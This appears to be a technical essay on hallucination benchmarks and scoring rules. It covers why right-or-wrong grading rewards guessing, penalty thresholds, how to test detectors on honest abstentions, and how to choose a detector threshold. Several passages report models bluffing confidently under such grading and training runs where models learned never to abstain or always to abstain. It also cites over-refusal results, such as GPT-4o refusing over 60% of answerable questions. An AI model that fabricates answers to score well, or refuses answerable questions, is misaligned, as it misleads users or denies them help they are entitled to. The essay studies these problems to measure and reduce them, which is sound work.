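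The denominator has another odd effect. If a model learns the answer to a question on which it used to abstain, its hallucination rate goes up, because the same number of wrong answers is now divided by fewer failures. This matters because Artificial Analysis includes the benchmark in its overall Intelligence Index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and "1 − hallucination rate" a weight of 5%. Here is the effect for a model with results like those of Claude Fable 5.2 on 100 questions:

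| Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Points from accuracy | Points from hallucination rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 12 | 9 | 7.90 | 2.14 | 10.04 |
| 80 | 12 | 8 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 80 | 11 | 9 | 8.00 | 2.25 | 10.25 |

In the second row, the model replaces an abstention with a correct answer, but its total falls slightly. In the third, it replaces a wrong answer with a correct one, and its total rises. The Net Score rises in both cases, as it should, from 67 to 68 in the second row and 69 in the third, so it is the safer figure for comparing accurate models.

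### Why guessing pays under right-or-wrong grading

AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer because most tests don't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, argues that this missing penalty is a main reason models still hallucinate. A later version appeared in *Nature*, with a title stating that evaluating models for accuracy "incentivizes hallucinations".

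The first of the argument's two stages concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof turns the language model into something like a hallucination detector. The detector gets an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's own rate of errors then has a lower bound:

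rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misclassified statements − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So if the detector misclassifies 15% of statements, the model will have an error rate of nearly 30%. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid errors but imitate its training text poorly.

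The second stage concerns later training, which could teach the model to abstain. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If p is the chance that a guess is right:

- expected score for guessing: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- expected score for abstaining: 0

Guessing never scores below abstaining, and it scores higher on average whenever the guess has some chance of being right. A randomly guessed birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) qualifies this for open questions, where guessing wins only if the model has some information to go on. On multiple-choice tests, guessing wins even for a model that knows nothing, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

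Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10, and its rubric may rank an abstention below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests will favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues think one more hallucination benchmark would change little, because hundreds of others would still reward guessing.

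The current Intelligence Index follows that advice only in part. It explicitly credits abstention through the 5% weight on AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. Its version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, prompts models for a confidence score but grades them only on whether their answers are right.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. The prompt names a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is:

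p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t because the pt terms cancel. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is higher than the stated threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points (ordinary right-or-wrong grading) |
| 0.5 | 1 point (the AA-Omniscience index) |
| 0.75 | 3 points |
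| 0.8 | 4 points |
| 0.9 | 9 points |

The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75; that penalty corresponds to t = 2/3.

Even a small penalty for wrong answers would have reversed the ranking of the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. If each wrong answer loses k points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75k and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26k, so the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini leads once k exceeds about 0.04. At k = 1, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

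Exams have long used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also used them in hallucination tests, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want to state the rule in the instructions, which makes the test an open-rubric evaluation, and to add it to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on.

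An example shows why it matters that the model knows the rule. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 40 it has a 95% chance of being right, on 30 an 80% chance, and on 30 a 30% chance. These are its expected scores if it behaves in three different ways:

| Behaviour | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 71 | 42 | −190 |
| Answers only when at least 90% confident | 38 | 36 | 20 |
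| Adjusts to the stated threshold | 71 | 54 | 20 |

If the threshold is hidden, developers have to guess which fixed behaviour will score best, and a model built for one penalty does badly under another. If the threshold is stated, the same model can do best under every penalty. Testers can also run the questions at several thresholds and check whether the model answers less often and more accurately as the threshold rises. The preprint calls a model that passes this check behaviourally calibrated. The check requires only counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, not confidence scores.

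Right-or-wrong grading also discourages the simple filter tested in the *Nature* article, which makes a model abstain if its two answers to a question disagree. The filter removed some correct answers along with wrong ones, so the accuracy of all four models fell. With a penalty of k points per wrong answer, the filter raises the score when k times the number of wrong answers it removes exceeds the number of correct answers it removes. The experiment shows that a simple way to reduce errors can lower a benchmark score, but not that changing the benchmarks would lead developers to train more honest models.

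### Objections to the argument and the remedy

It is still uncertain how much of the hallucination problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and his co-authors name two causes, missing knowledge and rewards for guessing, but do not separate them empirically. OpenAI's summary says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The theory shows that a model optimised for accuracy should guess, but not that today's models guess for that reason.

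Training experiments offer more direct support. In *KARL* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards soon stopped abstaining altogether. Their accuracy rose steadily, but they hallucinated at a high rate. This is the predicted effect, although the reward acted on the models directly, while a public leaderboard affects a model only through its developers' choices.

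*KARL* also found that models rewarded for abstaining often learned to abstain on every question. In this type of training, a model answers each question several times, and the software compares each reward with the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a group has six wrong answers, which score −1 each, and two abstentions, which score 0. The average is −0.75, so each abstention is 0.75 above it. The software then divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.43, which gives each abstention an advantage of 1.73. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points instead, the advantage is still 1.73, because the average and the standard deviation both grow ninefold. Reducing the penalty therefore makes no difference in such groups, as long as an abstention still scores higher than a wrong answer. A penalty that works in a test may need a different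 design in training.

A fixed penalty also sets a single balance between caution and usefulness. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a model trained with one penalty learns one threshold, so a user with different needs generally has to retrain it or choose another model. The paper instead trains models to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. It reports competitive calibration and little loss of general ability, which suggests that models can learn the behaviour that open-rubric tests require. *I-CALM* (2026) comes closer to everyday use by putting the payoffs in the prompt without changing the model.

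An open rubric measures how a model behaves when told the penalty for an error, but ordinary users rarely mention one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of commercial question-answering products, therefore keeps its scoring rule hidden. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%, but the products are given only the questions. The results reflect the caution that customers actually get, but they also depend on a threshold that the products' makers never agreed to, an unfairness that a stated rule avoids. Because the two designs measure different things, a model could do well on one and badly on the other. AA-Omniscience falls between them, since its instructions encourage abstention but give no number.

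High penalties also require very reliable reference answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an average error rate of 6.49% for questions in the knowledge test MMLU. If each of those errors caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a model that knew everything would be marked right only 93.5% of the time. At a threshold of 0.95, its best strategy would be to abstain on every question. The same paper gives an error rate of 57% for the virology questions, so the model would do best to abstain on all of those even at a threshold of 0.5. LLM graders also make mistakes, some of which favour confident bluffs.

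The three categories of correct, wrong and "I don't know" are crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They ignore how serious an error is, so a biography with one false date counts the same as one that is false throughout. They also have no place for a hedge, a vaguer but true answer, or a request for clarification. If a model knows that Kalai's birthday is in autumn but not the date, saying so is more useful than "I don't know", but the rule has no score for it. AA-Omniscience has a class for partially correct answers, but its index scores them no higher than abstentions.

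None of these scoring rules measures whether an abstention was justified. A model that declines gets 0 points whether or not it knows the answer. Missing out on a point somewhat discourages needless abstention, but a tester who wants examples of justified abstention can't count every zero as one. Tests that remove the needed knowledge, such as RefusalBench, are a better source of such examples.

### The benchmarks compared

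| Benchmark | What it tests | Contents | Source of labels or grades | Treatment of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Detectors, groundedness | Nearly 18,000 answers by six models | Human annotators | Separate rating for needless refusals |
| HaluEval | Detectors, mostly groundedness | 35,000 examples | Mostly by construction; people for 5,000 | Almost absent from the constructed pairs |
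| LLM-AggreFact | Detectors, groundedness | Claims and documents from 11 datasets | Human labels | No natural place, since it makes no claim |
| FaithBench | Detectors, groundedness | Summaries by ten models on which detectors disagreed | Human experts | Not a separate target of the test |
| OpenHalDet | Detectors, mixed tasks | 17 datasets | LLM judge | Excluded |
| FACTS Grounding | Models, groundedness | 1,719 requests with documents | Three LLM judges | Fails if it doesn't address the request |
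| Vectara's leaderboard | Models, groundedness | 7,731 articles | HHEM, a detector | Excluded; answer rate shown |
| SimpleQA Verified | Models, factuality | 1,000 questions | LLM judge | "Not attempted"; lowers one of the two shares in F |
| HalluLens (short questions) | Models, factuality | Questions from Wikipedia | LLM judge | Excluded; refusal rate shown |
| KGHaluBench | Models, factuality | Questions about entities | Automatic checks | Third outcome, as a share of all questions |
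| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Models, factuality | 3,000 questions | LLM judge | 0 points in the index; lowers the hallucination rate |

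## How to test a detector on honest "I don't know" answers

To measure how often a detector flags honest abstentions, a tester needs a few hundred clearly justified abstentions. The tester also needs similar-looking replies that the detector should flag. Otherwise, a detector that passed anything containing "I don't know" would get a perfect score.

An abstention can be justified because the source lacks the answer, because the model lacks the knowledge, or because the question has no answer. Often only some of these reasons apply. For example, a model may have learned a date that its source omits. Questions the source doesn't answer are suitable for testing groundedness detectors, while detectors that have no source to check can be tested on questions that fall outside the model's knowledge.

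### Removing the answer from the source

The simplest method is to take a question with a known supporting passage and delete that passage. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, did this for 400 questions from each of three datasets, then had a model search the remaining text with one of two search tools. These are the average results:

| Search tool | Refused | Answered wrongly | Answered correctly anyway |
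|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (keywords and meaning) | 76.7% | 12.8% | 10.5% |
| Logical (keywords with AND, OR, NOT) | 82.8% | 8.3% | 9.0% |

The correct answers show that deleting a passage doesn't always remove the answer, which may survive in another passage or in the model's memory. On one dataset, HotpotQA, the model answered 59.7% of questions correctly with no source, yet it refused 66.0% after the deletion when it used the hybrid tool. If the 400 questions were typical of the full set, the model refused at least 25.7% of them (59.7 + 66.0 − 100) even though it could have answered from memory, but the gap in the source justified those refusals.

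*Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) describes software that guards against duplicates of the deleted passage. The software splits documents into single facts, writes a question for each, and drops questions that are too similar in keywords or meaning. It then withholds one fact at a time and asks the matching question. GPT-4o abstained on 1.8% of 331 questions about Singapore government policy when given a basic prompt and no context, and on 60.7% when given a cautious prompt and five related facts. A tester who wants 200 abstentions may therefore need many more than 200 questions.

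Another method is to give the model documents that resemble the supporting ones but don't contain the answer. This is closer to a real search failure than giving it an empty source. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to construct unanswerable questions. It treats a question as answerable if the documents entail at least one claim in the reference answer.

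Their metric for models, Trust-Score, averages three scores, for refusals, for answers and for citations. The refusal score is itself an average:

refusal score = (F1 for refusing + F1 for answering) / 2

The refusal score averages a model's F1 for refusing and its F1 for answering, so a model can't score well by always refusing. In one test set, 793 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. A model that refused all 1,000 would have an F1 of 88.5% for refusing but 0 for answering, so its refusal score would be 44.2%.

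In Trust-Score, Song and colleagues count a needless refusal as a hallucination, so a detector scored against their definition would lose recall if it didn't flag one. A tester can keep their rule for which questions are answerable and relabel the refusals. That rule also treats a question as answerable when the documents support only one of several claims, so an honest abstention on the other claims needs its own label.

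### RefusalBench's controlled alterations

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, start from questions that leading models answered well and alter the question or its source so that a careful model should decline. They use 176 kinds of alteration in six categories:

- Ambiguity: a "bat" could be an animal or sports gear.
- Contradiction: the source puts revenue at both $10 million and $12 million.
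- Missing information: the name of the chief executive is absent.
- False premise: the question is about a company's non-existent "Mars division".
- Wrong level of detail: the question asks for a city's average income, but the source gives two people's salaries.
- Wrong kind of question: the question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the source gives only their dimensions.

Each category has three intensities. The model should refuse at medium and high intensity but still answer at low intensity, which tests for excessive caution.

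Four language models made the alterations to two sets of 100 questions. The same four then checked every altered item, which was kept only if all four approved it. The final benchmarks have 1,600 items with short answers and a single document, and 1,506 items with ten passages each.

The checkers agreed poorly, with κ as low as 0.061. Their raw agreement could still have been high because they approved most items. Two checkers that each approved a random 85% of items would agree on 74.5% of them, with a κ of 0. The low κ means that the checkers rarely rejected the same items. On the single-document set, models approved on average 91.0% of their own items and 82.1% of other models' items.

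Requiring all four checkers to approve an item removes any item that one of them rejects, but it doesn't remove items with faults that all four miss. A human audit is better evidence of quality. One expert reviewed 180 items from each benchmark and passed 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the others.

The remaining 7% to 12% could distort a detector's score. Suppose an alteration was meant to delete the chief executive's name but left it in. A plain "I don't know" would be a needless refusal, which a detector should still pass. But the answer "The document does not name the chief executive" would be false, and the test would count a detector's correct flag as a false positive.

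RefusalBench tests models. In its 2025 results, the best model refused for the right reason on 73.0% of the single-document items that called for refusal, and the best model on the ten-passage items did so on 47.4%. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on the single-document set, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable questions.

The models replied with codes such as REFUSE_MISSING, so their replies can't be used to test a detector on ordinary language. A tester could instead reuse the altered questions and sources and let a model reply in its own words. The missing-information items fit best, because when a source contradicts itself, the most helpful reply reports both figures, which is a grounded answer rather than an "I don't know".

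### The canary study

The gaps in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, the August 2026 test of three commercial question-answering products, were accidental. The authors collected one web document for each of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and uploaded all the documents to each product. They then found that 18 questions had no answer in the documents. They kept these as "canaries", because any answer to them must come from outside the documents. Each product received every question three times, which gave 54 canary trials per product:

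| Product and model | Canary trials answered | Correct among those | Accuracy when answering, all questions | Abstentions, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 (16.7%) | 6 | 97.5% | 11.1% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 12 (22.2%) | 6 | 98.0% | 3.3% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 53 (98.1%) | 33 | 97.0% | 0.2% |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but Google's product answered nearly every canary. Of its 53 answers, 33 were correct, so a model may know the answer to a canary even when the source doesn't contain it. A groundedness detector should flag all 53 answers, and a factuality detector should flag only the 20 wrong ones.

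The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product answered the fewest canaries. They disclose this affiliation and have released their logs. The prompts did not favour their product, because only the other two had an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* also treats the difference between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI as too small to rank them.

The canary trials also produced 88 abstentions, which could serve as a small test set for detectors. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained another 289 times on questions that the uploaded documents answered, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no citations. These abstentions were needless given the full set of documents, but probably justified given the text the model received. A tester should therefore save the retrieved text with every reply.

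The pipeline itself needs testing on known abstentions. In one paper's trial runs, the abstention classifier was failing silently, and its fallback would have scored every abstention as a wrong answer.

### Gaps in the model's knowledge, and questions without answers

If there is no source, the tester has to show that the model doesn't know the answer. One way, a small version of Kim and colleagues' re-elicitation test, is to ask the question several more times and require a best guess. If the model never gets it right, its original "I don't know" was probably justified. Ten wrong guesses aren't proof, because a model that answers correctly 10% of the time would still be wrong ten times in a row 35% of the time.

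*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) also compares a model's refusals with what the model knows, using two passes over the questions. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) similarly penalises an abstention on an answerable question as needless only if the model answered that question correctly with full evidence.

No model can know the answer to a question about an invented entity. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about concepts that don't exist and counts every reply except an abstention as a hallucination. Four people labelled 120 replies to check its LLM judge, which agreed with them at least as often as they agreed with one another. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses three sets of 4,144 to 4,730 questions. Each set includes both answerable questions and unanswerable ones, which have false premises or contain invented words.

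Using invented entities makes labelling easy because any specific answer about them is a fabrication. But a detector might react to the strange name instead of the reply, so the test should also include obscure real names. The tester should search for each invented name in case it exists.

Some questions about real things have no answer either. *AbstentionBench* covers six such situations: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the information is out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the question lacks necessary context, or the user's intent is unclear. A plain "nobody knows" suits only the first. A false premise calls for a correction, which is a factual claim that the detector has to check. Unsolved problems can later be solved, so testers should recheck questions about them before each run.

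### Building matched sets

Once the gaps are established, the tester can build sets of replies that differ in only one respect. For example, the short article about *Cry Pretty* gives only the album's release in September 2018, while the full one also gives the certification date, October 23, 2018. Each row below represents a set of such cases, built from different questions.

| Reply | Article | Correct verdict | Shortcut that fails |
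|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Short | Pass | Flag anything the article doesn't support |
| "I don't know." | Full | Pass, as a needless refusal | Flag anything unhelpful |
| "The article does not give the date." | Short | Pass | Flag any claim without a supporting sentence |
| "The article does not give the date." | Full | Flag | Pass anything worded as an abstention |
| "I don't know the date, but the album came out in September 2018." | Short | Pass | Flag any date that follows "I don't know" |
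| "I don't know, but it was March 3, 2019." | Short | Flag | Pass anything that contains "I don't know" |
| "March 3, 2019." | Short | Flag | Pass anything the article doesn't contradict |
| "October 23, 2018." | Full | Pass | Flag any specific answer |

The third and fourth rows have the same reply but different articles. A detector that used only the reply would label both rows the same way, so it would get exactly one right. By contrast, EMBER's paired phrases differ in wording but have the same content.

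*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how much LLM judges depend on the wording of their prompts, found flaws in its own test set by checking what a rule with no understanding would score. The same check is useful here. A rule that flags any reply containing a date that isn't in the article gets seven of the eight rows right and fails only on the false denial. Without that row, a simple text search would get a perfect score.

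One flaw in *JudgeSense* was that the wordings rotated in step with correct and incorrect answers, so the wording alone revealed the label. The same could happen here if "I don't know, but" appeared only in fabrications. The true partial answer in the fifth row prevents that. The tester should also vary the wording of the abstentions, using phrases such as "I have no record of that" or "The article covers the release, not the certification", and assign the wordings at random.

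Invented answers that follow a disclaimer are worth testing because some current benchmarks would misclassify them. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests the memory of healthcare assistants, identifies refusals by matching keywords, so it could count a reply as a refusal even if an invented answer followed the matching phrase. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) instead counts any specific guess as a hallucination, even if it is hedged and correct. That rule is too strict for testing a factuality detector, which should pass a correct guess.

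True partial answers are also difficult for existing detectors. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that the supplied text only partly answers. Its author labelled 20 replies by hand, leaving out pure refusals, and judged five to be free of unsupported claims. Ragas gave all 20 a faithfulness score below 1, partly because it counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Treating any score below 1 as a flag gives 75% accuracy and 100% recall, but a false-positive rate of 100%. No other threshold separated the five from the other 15. Five replies are very few, but the result shows that a detector can have reasonable-looking accuracy while flagging every reply that has no unsupported claims.

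Prewritten replies work for detectors that read only text. For detectors that use the model's activations or word probabilities, *PARALLAX* found that prewritten replies can distort the scores. Semantic entropy would give all five replies to the short article the same score. To test these detectors, the tester has to collect replies that the model wrote itself and sort them into the sets afterwards.

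An LLM judge can do most of this sorting. The one that Bang and colleagues use in HalluLens recognised abstentions with 96.67% accuracy. Its errors matter when the false positive rate is only a few percent. If 3% of the supposed abstentions were fabrications, correctly flagging them would raise a detector's measured false positive rate by about 3 percentage points. A person should therefore read every flagged abstention, which for a good detector is only a dozen or so.

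### Reporting the results

The tester should fix the threshold on separate questions, then report the flagged share of each set at that threshold. The abstention false-positive rate means little on its own, since a detector that never flags anything scores a perfect 0%. It belongs beside recall on fabrications. Here are invented results for a detector tested on 200 replies per set:

| Set | Should flag? | Flagged | Share | 95% interval |
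|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fabrications | Yes | 160 | 80% | 73.9% to 85.0% |
| Correct answers | No | 10 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Plain justified abstentions | No | 12 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| True denials ("The article does not give the date") | No | 16 | 8% | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| False denials (same words, full article) | Yes | 14 | 7% | 4.2% to 11.4% |
| Abstentions with a true partial answer | No | 50 | 25% | 19.5% to 31.4% |
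| Fabrications behind a disclaimer | Yes | 30 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |

In the first three rows, the detector has 80% recall and few false positives. But it flags false denials no more often than true ones, so it probably isn't checking denials against the article. It also misses 85% of fabrications that follow "I don't know", so it flags few plain abstentions at least partly because it recognises the phrase.

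The sets need only be roughly equal in size. *How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions when testing a model, but treats their diversity and difficulty as more important than the exact ratio. This advice is sensible for detector tests too, provided each set is large enough.

### How many abstentions are enough?

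The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which show the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. With p for the observed share, n for the number of replies and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 flags among 200 abstentions, p is 0.06 and the formula gives 0.0683 ± 0.0336, or 3.5% to 10.2%. The same 6% would be much less certain in a smaller set:

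| Flagged | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 | 6% | 2.1% to 16.2% |
| 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| 60 of 1,000 | 6% | 4.7% to 7.6% |

A detector that flags no abstentions in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. If its true rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n abstentions is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on f of about 3/n, so a detector that flags none of 300 abstentions could still have a true rate of about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 abstentions with no flags.

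These calculations assume that the replies are independent, which usually requires a different question for each. The canary study's interval for CustomGPT.ai, 9.0% to 28.7%, treats the 54 trials as independent, but they came from only 18 questions and the results hardly changed between repeats. Counting questions instead of trials, 3 of 18, widens the interval to 5.8% to 39.2%. RefusalBench has the same problem, since its 1,600 single-document items come from 100 questions.

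Varied wordings also create related replies. Suppose a tester writes five abstentions for each of 40 questions, and the correlation between verdicts on the same question is ρ. The 200 replies are then worth roughly:

effective number = 200 / (1 + 4ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, that is 67. A tester can avoid the problem by using one wording per question, or allow for it by resampling whole questions when calculating the interval. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* resamples whole questions for its overall quality scores.

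### Comparing two detectors

When two detectors score the same abstentions, separate intervals can hide a real difference. Suppose detector A flags 12 of 200 and detector B flags 24. Their intervals, 3.5% to 10.2% and 8.2% to 17.2%, overlap. But the detectors faced the same replies, so the tester can look at where they disagree:

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 2 |
| A passes | 14 | 174 |

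McNemar's test uses only the 16 replies on which the verdicts differ. If the detectors had the same false-positive rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 is:

p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ = 0.004

This is strong evidence that B flags more honest abstentions. The totals alone would not have been enough to show this, because with the same totals but only two flags in common, the detectors' disagreements would have split 22 to 10, and p would have been 0.05.

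The tester should run the same test on the fabrications, because B may flag more answers of every kind. When a tester compares many sets and detectors, some differences will look significant by chance. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* makes six comparisons of its quality scores, so it divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by six to get 0.0083. The result of 0.004 would still be significant at that threshold.

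McNemar's test also fits the comparison of CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI on the canaries, since both products faced the same 18 questions. The original analysis used Fisher's exact test, which is designed for separate groups, and got p = 1.00. One product answered 3 questions and the other answered 4, so McNemar's test also gives p = 1.00, regardless of how many questions both answered.

### Has anyone run the whole test?

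A short search found no published study that had. Several studies come close:

- Li and colleagues leave abstentions out of OpenHalDet's scores.
- *MAM-AI* counts only the refusals that Lynx flagged, so it gives no rate.
- Foo and colleagues test a search-based detector on GPT-4o's replies. It was right in 98.73% of its flags but missed 59.17% of mostly incorrect answers. They ran it only on replies that gave an answer. Their published rates imply that about 1,280 of the 3,310 replies were abstentions, which would have been more than enough to measure an abstention false-positive rate.
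- *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) comes closest, in a test of hallucinated code that includes solvable tasks as controls. On 138 hand-labelled replies, its judge found 93% of hallucinations with a precision of 0.89 and recognised every refusal.

The result for code is encouraging but limited. The authors rechecked every label where they disagreed with the judge, which may have made the judge look better. About 45 of the replies were hallucinations, so at most 93 were refusals, and even with no errors on 93 refusals, the true error rate could still be about 3%. The test also has nothing like the matched denials, in which the same sentence is true with one source and false with another.

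## Setting the threshold: catching fabrication against blocking correct answers

A test gives a detector's error rates at a particular threshold, but the operator still has to choose the threshold. A lower threshold catches more fabrications and blocks more correct answers. The best balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The harm from flagging an honest "I don't know" depends on what the system does after the flag.

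### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an answer is a hallucination. Passing the answer risks a miss, and flagging it risks a false positive, so the expected costs are:

- passing: p × cost of a miss
- flagging: (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

Flagging is cheaper when:

p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

If passing a fabrication is nine times as bad as blocking a correct answer, the operator should block any answer with more than a 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, probability of being fabricated. This means blocking an answer even if it is 85% likely to be right. Benchmark penalties for wrong answers use the same arithmetic, applied to a model deciding whether to answer.

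The rule works only if the detector's scores are calibrated, so that about 10% of answers with a score of 0.1 really are hallucinations. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, show how much this matters. Their system had the model Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions and then estimate whether each answer was right. It showed an answer only if the estimate exceeded a required level, 65% in one test and 85% in another. The researchers compared the raw estimates with calibrated ones, and also trained a separate "selector" on 8,000 labelled answers. These are the averages over both levels, as shares of all 2,000 TriviaQA questions:

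| Filter | Correct answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Wrong, of those shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 45.7% | 25.3% | 35.7% |
| Calibrated estimates | 15.6% | 4.6% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 26.4% | 4.5% | 14.5% |

Calibration corrected overconfident estimates, so the filter kept closer to the required level, but it did not change the ranking of the answers, and AUROC stayed at 0.779. Under the paper's scoring rule, which penalises wrong answers more at the higher level, the raw filter scored worse than never answering, and the calibrated one scored slightly better. But calibration can't add information, and at the 85% level the calibrated filter showed just two answers. The selector ranked answers better (AUROC 0.852), so it showed many more correct answers with about the same share of wrong ones.

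Calibration can also fail on new questions. Terven and colleagues applied the filter to NQ-Open without refitting it. At the 65% level, at most about 35% of the answers shown should have been wrong, but 63.2% were. This figure is too high because the exact-match grader rejected some answers that a human review found to be correct. Even after those corrections, the filter did not clearly beat a system that never answered.

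A change in prevalence has a similar effect. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on a test set in which half the answers are hallucinations, then deploys it where only 10% are. If the detector's scores for each kind of answer stay the same, its odds need rescaling:

true odds = s/(1 − s) × 0.1/0.9

Here s is the score from the balanced set. A score of 0.5 now means a 10% chance of hallucination, so with costs of 1 and 9 the threshold should be 0.5. Setting it at 0.1 would flag every answer with more than a 1.2% chance of hallucination.

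### Risk–coverage curves

When the costs are unknown, developers can plot the available trade-offs and let the operator choose. A risk–coverage curve uses two measures:

- coverage = answers shown / all questions
- risk = wrong answers shown / answers shown

Each threshold gives one point on the curve. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are informative, usually lowers risk too.

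Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, plot risk against coverage for SABER, a system that answers either from memory or from a retrieved text. Two small predictors use the model's activations to estimate whether each answer is right, and the system abstains if both estimates are below the threshold. They set the threshold at 0.5, which follows from their scoring, where a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. With Llama-3.1-8B, SABER answered 65.0% of questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. The best competing method, which prompted the model to say "I don't know" when unsure, answered 59.8% and got 28.8% of those wrong. At that method's coverage, SABER's risk was about half as high. SABER's score barely changed for thresholds between 0.40 and 0.55, so the exact threshold mattered little when both errors counted equally.

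Coverage and risk don't directly show how many correct answers a filter blocks. A reader can work that out if the paper also gives the share of wrong answers before filtering, π:

recall = 1 − coverage × risk / π

false-positive rate = 1 − coverage × (1 − risk) / (1 − π)

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong, and a filter lets through 65% of all answers (its coverage), of which 16% are wrong (its risk). The filter then blocks 65% of the wrong answers and 22% of the correct ones.

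These curves also don't usually show what happens to honest abstentions. The filters tested by Terven and colleagues count any abstention by the model as an unanswered question before the threshold applies, so flagging abstentions would not change coverage or risk.

### Fixed limits

An operator can also cap one kind of error and accept the resulting rate of the other. In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) chose the threshold with the highest F1 that kept precision at 70% or more. Their detector combines two entailment models with simple measures such as length and word overlap. On HaluEval's summaries, the chosen threshold was 0.377, which gave 71.2% precision and 85.1% recall.

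Half of the summaries were hallucinated, so these figures imply that the detector flagged 34% of the sound ones. If only 10% were hallucinated and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be just 22%. A cap on the false-positive rate is less sensitive to changes in prevalence, but the operator should set separate caps for correct answers and abstentions.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods turn a fixed limit into a statistical guarantee. To catch at least 95% of hallucinations, a developer would:

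1. Collect known hallucinations, for example 99 of them.
2. Score each one with the detector.
3. Set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score.
4. Flag every new answer that scores at least that high.

A new hallucination of the same type is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The detector misses it only if it falls in the lowest five, a 5% chance. In general, with n hallucinations and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)α, rounded down.

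The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or uninformative, but new hallucinations must resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It covers only average recall, so recall can be much lower on a particular topic. It also doesn't limit false positives.

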